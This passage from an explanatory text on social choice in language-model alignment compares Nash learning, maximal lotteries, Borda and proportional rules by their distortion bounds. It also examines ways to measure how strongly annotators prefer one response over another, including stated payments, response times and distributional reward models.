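In the running example, if the base policy returns A, B and C equally often and β is 0.1, the Nash policy returns A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. The IPO policy returned A 33% of the time and B 65%. B's easy wins over C have little effect under Nash learning because the equilibrium policy rarely returns C.

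A language model can produce too many responses to list in a matrix, so developers approximate the equilibrium through self-play. The policy generates responses that compete against those from current or earlier versions of itself, and training makes the winners more likely. If preferences are cyclic, the policy can keep shifting from one response to another, because favoring any response gives an advantage to another that beats it. With suitable updates, the average of the policies from all rounds still approaches the equilibrium.

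The main argument for Nash learning over reward models is that a single score per response cannot represent a cycle of preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that cyclic or intransitive preferences occur in human preference data as well as in strategic games. It also notes that when no response has a majority over the others, the Nash policy must randomise, even without a penalty. It proposes a game where players move in sequence instead of simultaneously. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) studies a version with risk-sensitive players.

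### Influence in proportion to numbers

A maximal lottery gives the same result whether the majority is 50.1% or 99%. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that standard training and Nash learning both behave this way when there is no penalty. If two responses are almost tied, a tiny change in opinion switches the policy from always returning one to always returning the other. A penalty makes the change more gradual. For example, if β is 0.1 and the base policy returns both responses equally often, a 50.1% majority leads the Nash policy to return the preferred response just 50.25% of the time.

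Kim and colleagues want each group's influence to match its size. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same response first, and write w for its share of the population. Their method has to meet two new conditions:

- Proportional alignment: the policy returns each group's favourite with probability at least αw, where α is above 0 and at most 1. If α is 1, the match is exact.
- Bounded manipulation: by misreporting its preferences, a group can raise the probability of its favourite to at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is above 0 and the two constants add up to 1. Only a group that includes everybody can then be sure of getting its favourite every time.

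Borda and maximal lotteries fail both conditions. Maximal lotteries also fail monotonicity, which requires that gaining support never make a response less likely. The example of a and c shows this failure.

Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and returns that person's favourite, satisfies all these conditions. It also gives nobody a reason to misreport their ranking, because a person's ranking matters only if they are picked, and they then get their first choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the leading example of a rule with this property.

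But random dictatorship requires knowing people's first choices, which we can't always work out from pairwise data. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses x, y, z and half rank them z, y, x. Every pair is tied, and the first places go to x and z. If half instead rank them y, x, z and half rank them z, x, y, every pair is still tied, but the first places go to y and z. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first places are consistent with the comparisons and build a policy close to them. A response's share of first places cannot exceed its lowest win rate against any opponent, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to all the others. In the running example, these limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, which add up to 100%, so the pairwise data determine the shares exactly.

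The table compares three policies in the running example by their average utility.

| Policy | Case I | Case II | Best response's average divided by the policy's, in the worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (maximal lottery) | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.57 |
| Always B (Borda) | 4.6 | 9.4 | 2.00 |
| A 60%, B 40% (proportional) | 7.36 | 7.36 | 1.28 |

The maximal lottery is right in case I, where Borda's choice gives half as much utility, and wrong in case II. The proportional policy is never the best of the three, but it avoids the largest losses. Its average utility is the same in both cases only because of the numbers in this example.

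Proportionality is also limited, because it considers only first choices. If everyone ranks the same response second and nobody ranks it first, random dictatorship never returns it, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite. Kim and colleagues also offer an adjustable version of their method that can give up some proportionality to favour a Condorcet winner.

### Why noisy answers help

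The last column of the table compares only two sets of utilities, but many others fit the same rankings. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule delivers. If people always choose the option they prefer, distortion can be extremely large. Suppose the majority in the running example values A at 0.001 and the other responses at almost nothing, while the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. Returning A then gives less than a six-hundredth of B's average utility, and we could make the ratio between them as large as we like. The proportional policy does better because it returns B at least 40% of the time, which gives at least 40% of B's average.

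Researchers have usually limited such extremes by assuming that each person's utilities add up to 1. Plurality then has the lowest distortion of any rule that picks a single option. Its winner has at least 1/m of the first places among m options, and each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, so its average utility is at least 1/m². The distortion can therefore be as high as about m². Borda and all rules that always elect Condorcet winners have infinite distortion, because they can pick an option that nobody ranks first, which may be worth nothing to anyone. Gölz and colleagues regard plurality's top ranking as a drawback of the framework, since few social choice theorists think it is the best rule. Even rules that choose at random cannot avoid distortion of order √m.

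Answers become more informative if people sometimes choose the option they like less, as long as they do so more often when the gap in utility between the options is small. If each annotator in the running example follows the Bradley–Terry model with η at 1 per point of utility, the comparisons now differ between the two cases.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | 65% | 71% | 73% |
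| Case II | 44% | 71% | 99.99% |

In case II, the majority prefers A so weakly that 27% of its answers favour B. B therefore beats A overall, although 60% of annotators like A better. In case I, the minority's answers are noisy too, which raises A's win rate. Borda and the maximal lottery now pick the better response in both cases.

This works only if the answers are noisy enough. Once η exceeds about 1.6 per point, A again beats B in case II, and the maximal lottery picks the worse response. Borda's error in case I returns at about 1.9. When two responses are one point apart, people would choose correctly 83% of the time at η = 1.6 and 87% at η = 1.9.

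### How much average utility each method can lose

Gölz and colleagues prove general limits for this kind of noise. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same η. If each person makes a single comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is close to 1 when η is small and about η/2 when it is large. The limit applies even with an unlimited number of people.

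This loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest near zero and then flattens. Suppose people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, so that η is about 4.6. A utility gap of 0.1 then raises the chance of being chosen from 50% to 61%. A gap of 1 is ten times as large but raises the chance to 99%, an increase only a little over four times as large. Many people with weak preferences can therefore outweigh a few with strong ones.

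The proof uses this to construct a case where comparisons don't reveal the best option. With η at 4.6, suppose 19% of people value one special option at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value the special option at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's strong preferences and the majority's weak ones cancel almost exactly, and a slight adjustment to the group sizes gives both options in every comparison an equal chance of winning. The comparisons then give no rule a way to identify the special option, so if there are many options, any rule will rarely pick it. The special option has an average utility of about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, a ratio of 2.3. Replacing 0.1 with smaller values and adjusting the group sizes brings the ratio up to D, which is 2.34.

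If each person makes several comparisons, an elaborate rule might find the special option from patterns in individual answers. The limit still holds for any rule that selects an option with probability at most 1/m when that option loses to every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

Maximal lotteries achieve the limit exactly. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

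σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · u − (σ(η) − ½) · v.

The number η/4 is the slope of the curve at zero, and σ(η) − ½ is how far it rises by the time the gap reaches 1. Let u be a person's utility for a response drawn from the maximal lottery, and v their utility for the response with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any response, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. Averaging the right-hand side then gives

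(η/4) · (lottery's average utility) ≥ (σ(η) − ½) · (best average utility).

The best average utility is therefore at most (η/4)/(σ(η) − ½) times the lottery's, and this number equals D.

For Borda, the best-known proof has to use the inequality twice, because the Borda winner may not beat the best response directly and may only do better than that response against the comparison distribution. This gives an upper limit of D². Gölz and colleagues also construct populations for which Borda's distortion is close to η when η is large, about twice that of maximal lotteries. The table gives the limits for three values of η.

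| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Borda: at least | Borda: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The results also apply to leaderboards that rank AI models by Bradley–Terry scores. In the worst case, another model could give users several times as much welfare as the one ranked first. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise majority wins, would give more reliable rankings in practice.

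### When the policy must stay near the base policy

The discussion so far has assumed that the policy can return any response, but developers usually keep it near the base policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that, under this limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with η, even compared with the best policy that stays within the same limit.

A numerical version of their example has three responses and sets η to 10. Almost everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but about one person in 2,200 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Against c, a wins 0.035% of the time and b wins 0.050%, because of the few people who value b. If annotators compare a and b almost exclusively with c, the reward model gives b a higher reward than a, although a is worth about 220 times as much on average.

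This matters when the base policy almost never returns c, the response with the highest reward, and the limit on departure from that policy prevents training from making c common. Training then leads the policy to return b rather than a. Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion has no upper bound for a given η if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently.

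Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D in all these settings because the proof compares the Nash policy directly with the best policy inside the limit, which is one of the opponents the Nash policy must at least tie. If the developer uses a penalty instead of a limit, the guarantee applies to comparisons with every policy no further from the base policy than the Nash policy is.

Later work is more favourable to standard training. The example depends on annotators very often seeing a response that the base policy hardly ever gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies standard training with clipping, which caps the fitted rewards before the developer trains the policy. Let R be the largest ratio between a response's probabilities under the comparison distribution and the base policy. The paper finds that, in a representative range of penalty strengths,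 distortion grows roughly in proportion to η · log R, not exponentially with η. If the comparison distribution is the same as the base policy, distortion is at most a constant times η, so Nash learning's distortion of about η/2 is lower by at most a constant factor.

According to a public summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss from a mismatch is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This gives developers a reason to compare responses from the model they are about to train. Reusing old comparisons of another model's responses is riskier, because many of those responses may be ones the new model rarely gives.

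### Guarantees for groups

A good average for a population can hide bad results for some members. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that have some information about their users, such as their age or settings, and can respond to them differently. In the running example, a system with access to each annotator's group could give A to the majority and B to the minority. Everyone would then get a utility of 10 in both cases, more than any single policy for everyone could achieve.

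If groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each. But one person can be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert. With 20 such attributes there are about a million combinations, too many to learn a policy for each. The method from Brodkey and colleagues instead keeps one lottery per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. After each comparison, it updates the lotteries for that user's groups and gives more weight to those that did better than the current mixture. The final policy is the average over all rounds.

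With enough comparisons, the distortion within each group is at most D, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. The guarantee is stronger for a group whose members all share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to return every time. That group's distortion approaches 1, whatever η is.

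Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on 1,497 artificial sets of ratings, made by a language model playing people of different ages and backgrounds as it rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The learning methods received one comparison per person, and the researchers used the ratings as utilities to measure the results. The table shows average distortion for whichever group did worst.

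| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Group method, treating everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning raised the population's average but harmed some subgroups. The worst-off group of coffee drinkers did better under random choice. In these tests, people always chose the option they had rated higher, so the theory gave no guarantee. With noisier answers (η = 4), the coffee figures were 1.09 for the group method and 1.27 for Nash learning.

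The researchers describe the studies as exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, and all the lotteries had to stay fairly close to random choice, which limits how badly any method can do. Treating ratings as utilities also assumes that each step on the rating scale means the same difference in utility.

### The case for compromise

Distortion measures a rule's worst case, but a rule with a poor worst case can still do well on typical preferences. If everyone's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Borda's choice, B, has the higher average utility when the majority places it more than a third of the way from C to A. If every position is equally likely, B is better two times out of three. Treating positions as equally likely is open to the same objection as Borda's appeal to ignorance, but the worst case also rests on an assumption, that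 the utilities are the least favourable possible.

The argument for B is stronger when the groups are nearly equal. If 51% rank A over B over C and 49% rank B over C over A, a maximal lottery still always picks A, the last choice of almost half the annotators. A has the higher average only if the majority places B less than 4% of the way from C to A. B, which nobody ranks last, seems a much safer choice here, as long as nobody added C to make B look better.

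People may also value compromise for its own sake. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. Halpern and colleagues suggest multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them, which favours broad approval. With two people, the first response would score 4 and the second 3.

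But a middle rank does not guarantee that an option is a fair compromise. In case I, the majority gets a utility of only 1 from B, while the minority would get 8 from A. If we multiply the utilities of ten annotators, six from the majority and four from the minority, the product is therefore much larger for A. In case II, the product is larger for B, because A is worth nothing to the minority and so its product is zero.

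## Measuring how strong a preference is

Pairwise comparisons don't reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another. A developer can ask people directly, or infer the strength of their preferences from other signals, such as how long they take to answer. These methods don't require assuming that the steps in a ranking are equal, but they do require other assumptions, especially for comparing one person's preferences with another's.

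### Trade-offs between prompts

Strength of preference matters even if nobody disagrees. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a single person, such as a model's developer, and data that record which of two responses to a prompt this person prefers. They prove that no algorithm using only such data can pick the person's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models.

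The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a safe dose of a drug and the other asks for a synonym. Model 1 gives the better dose, and model 2 gives the better synonym. One developer cares more about doses and prefers model 1 overall. Another developer, who is building a thesaurus, agrees about which dose and which synonym are better but prefers model 2 overall. The two developers would always agree when comparing responses to the same prompt, so the algorithm gets the same data from each and must choose the same model for both. That model is the wrong choice for one of them, however many comparisons the algorithm has.

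Both developers would choose a model with the better dose and the better synonym if one were feasible. But the penalty for departing from the base policy and the limited size of the network often force trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these may just have labels that most annotators would reject.

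The problem has the same form as comparing utilities between people. Whitfill and Slocum show that if someone's preferences among models satisfy the axioms of expected utility, we can represent them by adding up rewards over prompts. We can add a different constant to each prompt's rewards without changing the preferences they represent, but if we multiply the rewards, we must use the same factor for every prompt. We cannot learn how the units for different prompts are related from comparisons within prompts.

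Bradley–Terry rewards don't measure preference strength in a common unit, because the gaps between them reflect how much annotators agree, not how much the choice matters. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so developers can't observe how often annotators would agree on a given pair.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay. An annotator picks the better response and states the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the other one. If w is the stated payment for moving from response y to response y′, training the reward model minimises the sum of

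(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

over all comparisons. If the payments are accurate and utility is linear in money, then with enough data these rewards lead to the best feasible model.

In the running example, suppose annotators would pay one dollar per unit of utility. In case I, 60% would pay 9 dollars to get A instead of B, and 40% would pay 2 dollars to get B instead of A. The fitted reward of A is therefore higher than that of B by 0.6 · 9 − 0.4 · 2 = 4.6, which is the true difference in average utility. In case II, the difference is 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 10 = −3.4, so B gets the higher reward.

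The method also has a version without a separate reward model, called cardinal DPO. Its loss is (βd − w)², where d is how far training has shifted the log-odds of the two responses. IPO pulls d towards 1/(2β) for every comparison, but cardinal DPO pulls it towards w/β, which is larger for improvements that people value more.

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgments from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The labellers reported that stating an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer. The amounts they stated included 6.34 for getting a full answer about data structures instead of an error message, and only 0.13 for getting a more formal and informative definition of "nuclear family". On a small set of pairs used to check consistency, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

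A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the comparisons, so the amounts are not just noise. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This argument is weaker because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise within each comparison but allows the gaps between different pairs of responses to have any distribution.

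### Three experiments with payments

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge which model they preferred overall. The algorithms could output any mixture of the two models. In this setting, DPO puts more weight on the model that wins on more prompts, while cardinal DPO puts more on the one with the higher total payments.

Over 401 trials, cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, which add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct if the labeller was indifferent. This is good evidence that stated payments contain useful information about trade-offs, although DPO was right five times out of six just by counting wins. Cardinal DPO's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because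 Whitfill and Slocum tried several set-ups in a pilot and expanded one that had given promising results.

In the second experiment, a simulation, a reward model's scores served as the true utilities. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either the exact difference in score (Cardinal DPO) or only its sign (DPO). Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and its reward after 2,000 steps was higher than DPO's after 14,000. The experiment shows how much exact intensities would help, but people can't state their preferences that precisely.

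The third experiment used the amounts the labellers had stated. The table gives the results in per cent, and its first five rows show how often each trained model ranked a pair of responses the same way the labeller did.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by an AI model | 46.0 | 49.0 |
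| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Cardinal DPO did better on the more important pairs and worse on matters of style, as intended. But both models were close to chance on the full set, and both lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these figures. The choice of β mattered more than the method. With β at 0.01, DPO scored 50% on the full set and cardinal DPO scored 65%, while with β at 0.25 both scored 34%.

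The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier experiments in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ much. If everyone overstated their payments by the same factor, the best model would not change, because it depends only on the ratios between payments. The result would change if people overstated the value of safety more than the value of style, for example because valuing safety sounds responsible.

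Payments also depend on wealth. Suppose the minority in case II are poorer, so a dollar is worth ten times as much to them as to the majority. They would then pay only 1 dollar to get B, and the fitted reward of A would exceed B's by 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 1 = 0.2, even though B has the higher average utility. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which removes such differences in scale but also removes real differences in how much people care.

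They avoid this problem in their theory by assuming the aim is to satisfy one developer's preferences, not to combine those of many people. Five labellers may be enough to estimate what a developer wants if they understand the developer's priorities, but they are far too few to represent a model's users.

### Two comparisons from the same person

Developers can also learn more by asking each person for slightly more than a single choice between two responses. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. It scales each person's weights so their squares add up to 1, and assumes the developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction in feature space.

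Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average utility. For each person, the developer picks a random direction q and asks about two responses that differ in that direction. The developer records q if the person prefers the response further along q, and zero otherwise. The directions recorded for a person with given weights come from a half-circle (or half-sphere) centred on those weights, so their components perpendicular to the weights average to zero. The average of all the recorded values is therefore proportional to the average weights, with a factor of 1/π when there are two features.

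In the earlier example, 60% of annotators valued length plus clarity and 40% valued only brevity. After scaling, the first group's weights on length and clarity are (0.71, 0.71) and the second group's are (−1, 0). Their average, weighted by group size, is (0.02, 0.42). The averaged weights put G above F, as both groups prefer, whereas the linear Bradley–Terry reward put F above G.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) restates the result that learning expected reward from anonymous preferences is impossible in general. Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone's weights have the same overall size. If the 40% cared ten times as much as the rest, their answers to every comparison would stay the same, but the true average weight on length would be strongly negative.

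One comparison per person also gives no information about some kinds of disagreement. Suppose half of a population wants formal responses and the other half wants informal ones equally strongly. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would in a second population divided in the same way over long and short responses. A developer who wants to avoid controversial responses needs to know which feature divides people. If each person chooses between a formal and an informal response in two different pairs, everyone in the first population will choose the same style both times. Only about half of the second population will, because their choices depend on small differences in length.

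Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. One answer per person about whether they strongly prefer a response is also enough, for almost any fixed threshold of what counts as strong. Developers could then penalise responses whose utility varies a lot between people, or choose a set of responses in which most people like at least one.

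These results depend on features that link many different comparisons. In the running example, we cannot distinguish case I from case II even though every annotator has compared all three pairs.

### The best of three

Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three responses. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across people, so those who like one response may tend to like another. They prove that one can recover these correlations from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise choices.

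Suppose three responses x, y and z have the same average utility across people. In any pair, half of people then prefer each response, however the utilities are correlated. If the utilities are independent and equally variable, each response is the best of the three for a third of people. But if y and z are near-copies that each person values almost equally, x is the best for about half of people, and y and z for about a quarter each.

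Correlations help predict what someone who likes one response will think of another, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets. Correlations are less helpful for finding average utilities. If utilities are jointly normal, a response that a majority prefers always has the higher average, so the model would rank A above B in both cases of the running example. That ranking would be wrong in case II because the utilities there are far from normally distributed.

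### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain this. In the model, evidence about the two options builds up as a random walk that drifts at a rate v, the difference in utility, and the person answers when the walk reaches b or −b. A more cautious person has a higher b. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with η equal to 2b. The average response time is b · tanh(bv)/v, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

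If b is 1 for everyone, A wins 61% of its comparisons with B in case I and 53% in case II. The difference between the two cases is much clearer in the response times.

| | Majority's utility gap | Majority's average time | Minority's utility gap | Minority's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | 9 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Case II | 1 | 0.76 | 10 | 0.10 |

Most of the quick answers favour A in case I and B in case II.

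Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility differences. They count each answer as +1 or −1, weight it by a function of its response time, and average the results. If the threshold b is 1, an answer after 0.1 units of time gets a weight of 9, one after 0.76 gets 0.38, and one after 2 gets almost zero. They prove that only one smooth weighting function gives the right average for every distribution of preferences. They also show how to estimate b from how rare very fast answers are, since even a strong preference takes some time to reach the threshold.

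With enough data, this method finds the response with the highest average utility, even if each annotator answers anonymously and only once. Choices alone cannot guarantee this, as the lower bound on distortion shows. In simulations, the usual method's error stopped falling after a certain amount of data, while the new method's error kept falling.

Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and 10 dollars later. They measured how closely the estimated weights on money and delay matched the average of weights fitted to each person separately. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the new method scored about 0.998 and the usual method about 0.994. The improvement is small, and choices about money and delay are much simpler than choices between long chatbot responses.

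The method assumes that everyone has the same b. If b is 1 for most people, an annotator with a b of 2 and a true utility gap of 10 would seem to have a gap of only about 4. Reading the responses also takes time, and for long texts it could easily take longer than deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a method with weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times within a group, such as one annotator's answers, to judge which preferences are stronger. However, ordering each annotator's answers separately does not show whether one annotator's strong preference should outweigh another's.

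### Lotteries over prompts

Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as another way to measure intensity. The earlier lottery was a gamble between responses to one prompt, but lotteries over prompts could help with trade-offs between prompts. For example, an annotator could choose between a model that gives a safer drug dose in 1% of conversations and one that gives a better synonym in p% of them. If the annotator is indifferent when p is 50, they value the improvement in the dose 50 times as much as the improvement in the synonym.

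As with other lottery utilities, this assumes that people follow the axioms of expected utility. Attitudes to risk should matter less here than in a single gamble, because a model answers so many prompts that the percentages are close to actual frequencies. But they might still affect the answers of someone who imagines using the model only once.

### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement in ordinary comparison data. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the scores of response y follow a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The loss for a comparison in which an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻ is

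−log Φ((μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²)).

Unlike Thurstone's method with equal standard deviations, a model that lets the spread differ between options can fit the running example almost perfectly. If A has a wide spread and B and C have very narrow ones, with B's mean just above C's and both slightly below A's, then A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B nearly always beats C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measure disagreement in a dataset by calculating the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. A lower share indicates more disagreement. The share was 0.89 for comparisons labelled by helpfulness and 0.77 for those labelled by harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the conflicting criteria in the combined data, although the model was not given the criterion behind each label.

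Developers can also use the spread to avoid controversial responses, ranking each response by a low percentile of its scores instead of the mean. The table shows the results, in per cent, for models trained on both kinds of label. The categorical version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed list of evenly spaced scores.

| Model and ranking | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
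|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal version, 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical version, mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical version, 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Ranking by the 1st percentile made the models less likely to prefer harmful responses, with little or no reduction in helpfulness. In the categorical version, the loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, so the comparisons provide no evidence that the scores are evenly spaced. This gives the percentile another advantage over the mean, because changing the spacing could change the order of the means but not the order of the percentiles.

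Avoiding controversial responses does not always protect the people who are worst off. In the running example, scoring responses by a low percentile would favour B because A has the wider spread. This is sensible in case II, where A is worth nothing to the minority, but not in case I, where A is valuable even to the minority. Both cases produce the same comparisons, and therefore the same estimated spreads.

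An even split is also ambiguous, because annotators may have opposite preferences, or they may have no preference but be required to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can distinguish lasting differences in preference from this kind of indifference. Letting annotators answer "no preference" would be a simple way to get some of this information.

### Score voting and relative utilitarianism

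In score voting, each voter gives every option a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. Voters can show that they value their second choice almost as much as their first. To add up these scores as utilities, we have to assume that a point represents the same amount of utility for every voter.

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, then adds them up. The result therefore depends on which options are available. The table shows the average rescaled utilities in case II for three menus. The majority values a new option, D, at 5, and the minority values it at −90.

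| Menu | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.94 | B |
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B, C, D | 0.96 | 0.94 | A |

Nobody's utilities for A or B change. When we remove C, the majority's small gap between A and B becomes as large as the minority's gap of 10, so the method becomes majority voting. When we add D, the minority's gap between A and B shrinks to a tenth of their new range. The majority could therefore make A win by nominating something the minority hates.

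Rescaling over all conceivable options would avoid this, but it has the same drawback as the broad version of the Borda count. Score voting also avoids the problem if voters judge options against fixed descriptions, such as "dangerous" for 0 and "fully answers the question" for 10. But if voters give their favourite 10 and their least favourite 0 on every menu, score voting has the same problem as relative utilitarianism.

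### Objections to measuring intensity

The economist Lionel Robbins rejected cardinal utility in 1932, and Kenneth Arrow followed him in using only rankings in social choice. Maskin defends this approach because nobody can verify a claim about how strong a preference is. He thinks choices between lotteries don't solve the problem, because it is doubtful that attitudes to risk matter morally when the options themselves involve no uncertainty.

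Sometimes making annotators pay the amount they stated would partly answer this objection, because they would have a reason to be accurate. Whitfill and Slocum describe this design as ideal but difficult to use with language models. The payments would also show only how much money a person is willing to give up, not how large that sacrifice is compared with another person's.

Maskin also objects that score voting lets people gain by exaggerating, even with only two options. Suppose annotators in case II score only A and B. If they all report their utilities as scores, B wins with an average of 9.4 to A's 6. But if the majority lowers its score for B from 9 to 0, A wins by 6 to 4. Majority voting between two options gives nobody a reason to misreport, though rules based on rankings also encourage strategic voting when there are more options.

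This objection is much more serious for voters than for paid annotators, because voters have to live with the result, while annotators usually get the same wage whichever response wins. But annotators may have other incentives. Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses for agreement, which could encourage labellers to guess what others would say. Annotators paid per task might also answer quickly to earn more, and a method based on response times would then overestimate how strongly they feel.

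Annotators' reports of intensity are also hard to check, because a careless number looks the same as a careful one. Developers can at least repeat questions and discard annotators whose answers are unstable. Rescaling the answers is a reasonable correction if annotators are only helping to estimate a developer's own preferences, since differences in how they use the scale are then measurement errors. If they represent a wider population, rescaling is also a decision about how much each person's preferences should count.

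In elections, measuring intensity by payments would give rich voters more influence, and rescaling everyone's preferences to the same range would ignore differences in what they have at stake. Maskin points out that even if intensity should have no role in elections, as some people would say, it remains central to much of welfare economics, where the options are policies.

People who vote on public AI leaderboards are in some ways more like voters in an election than paid annotators. They may want a particular company's model to win, and some can submit many votes. If the operator gave more weight to strong preferences, these people could claim that all of theirs were strong. Inferring strength from response times would not prevent this exaggeration, since anyone who knew that fast answers counted more could answer faster.
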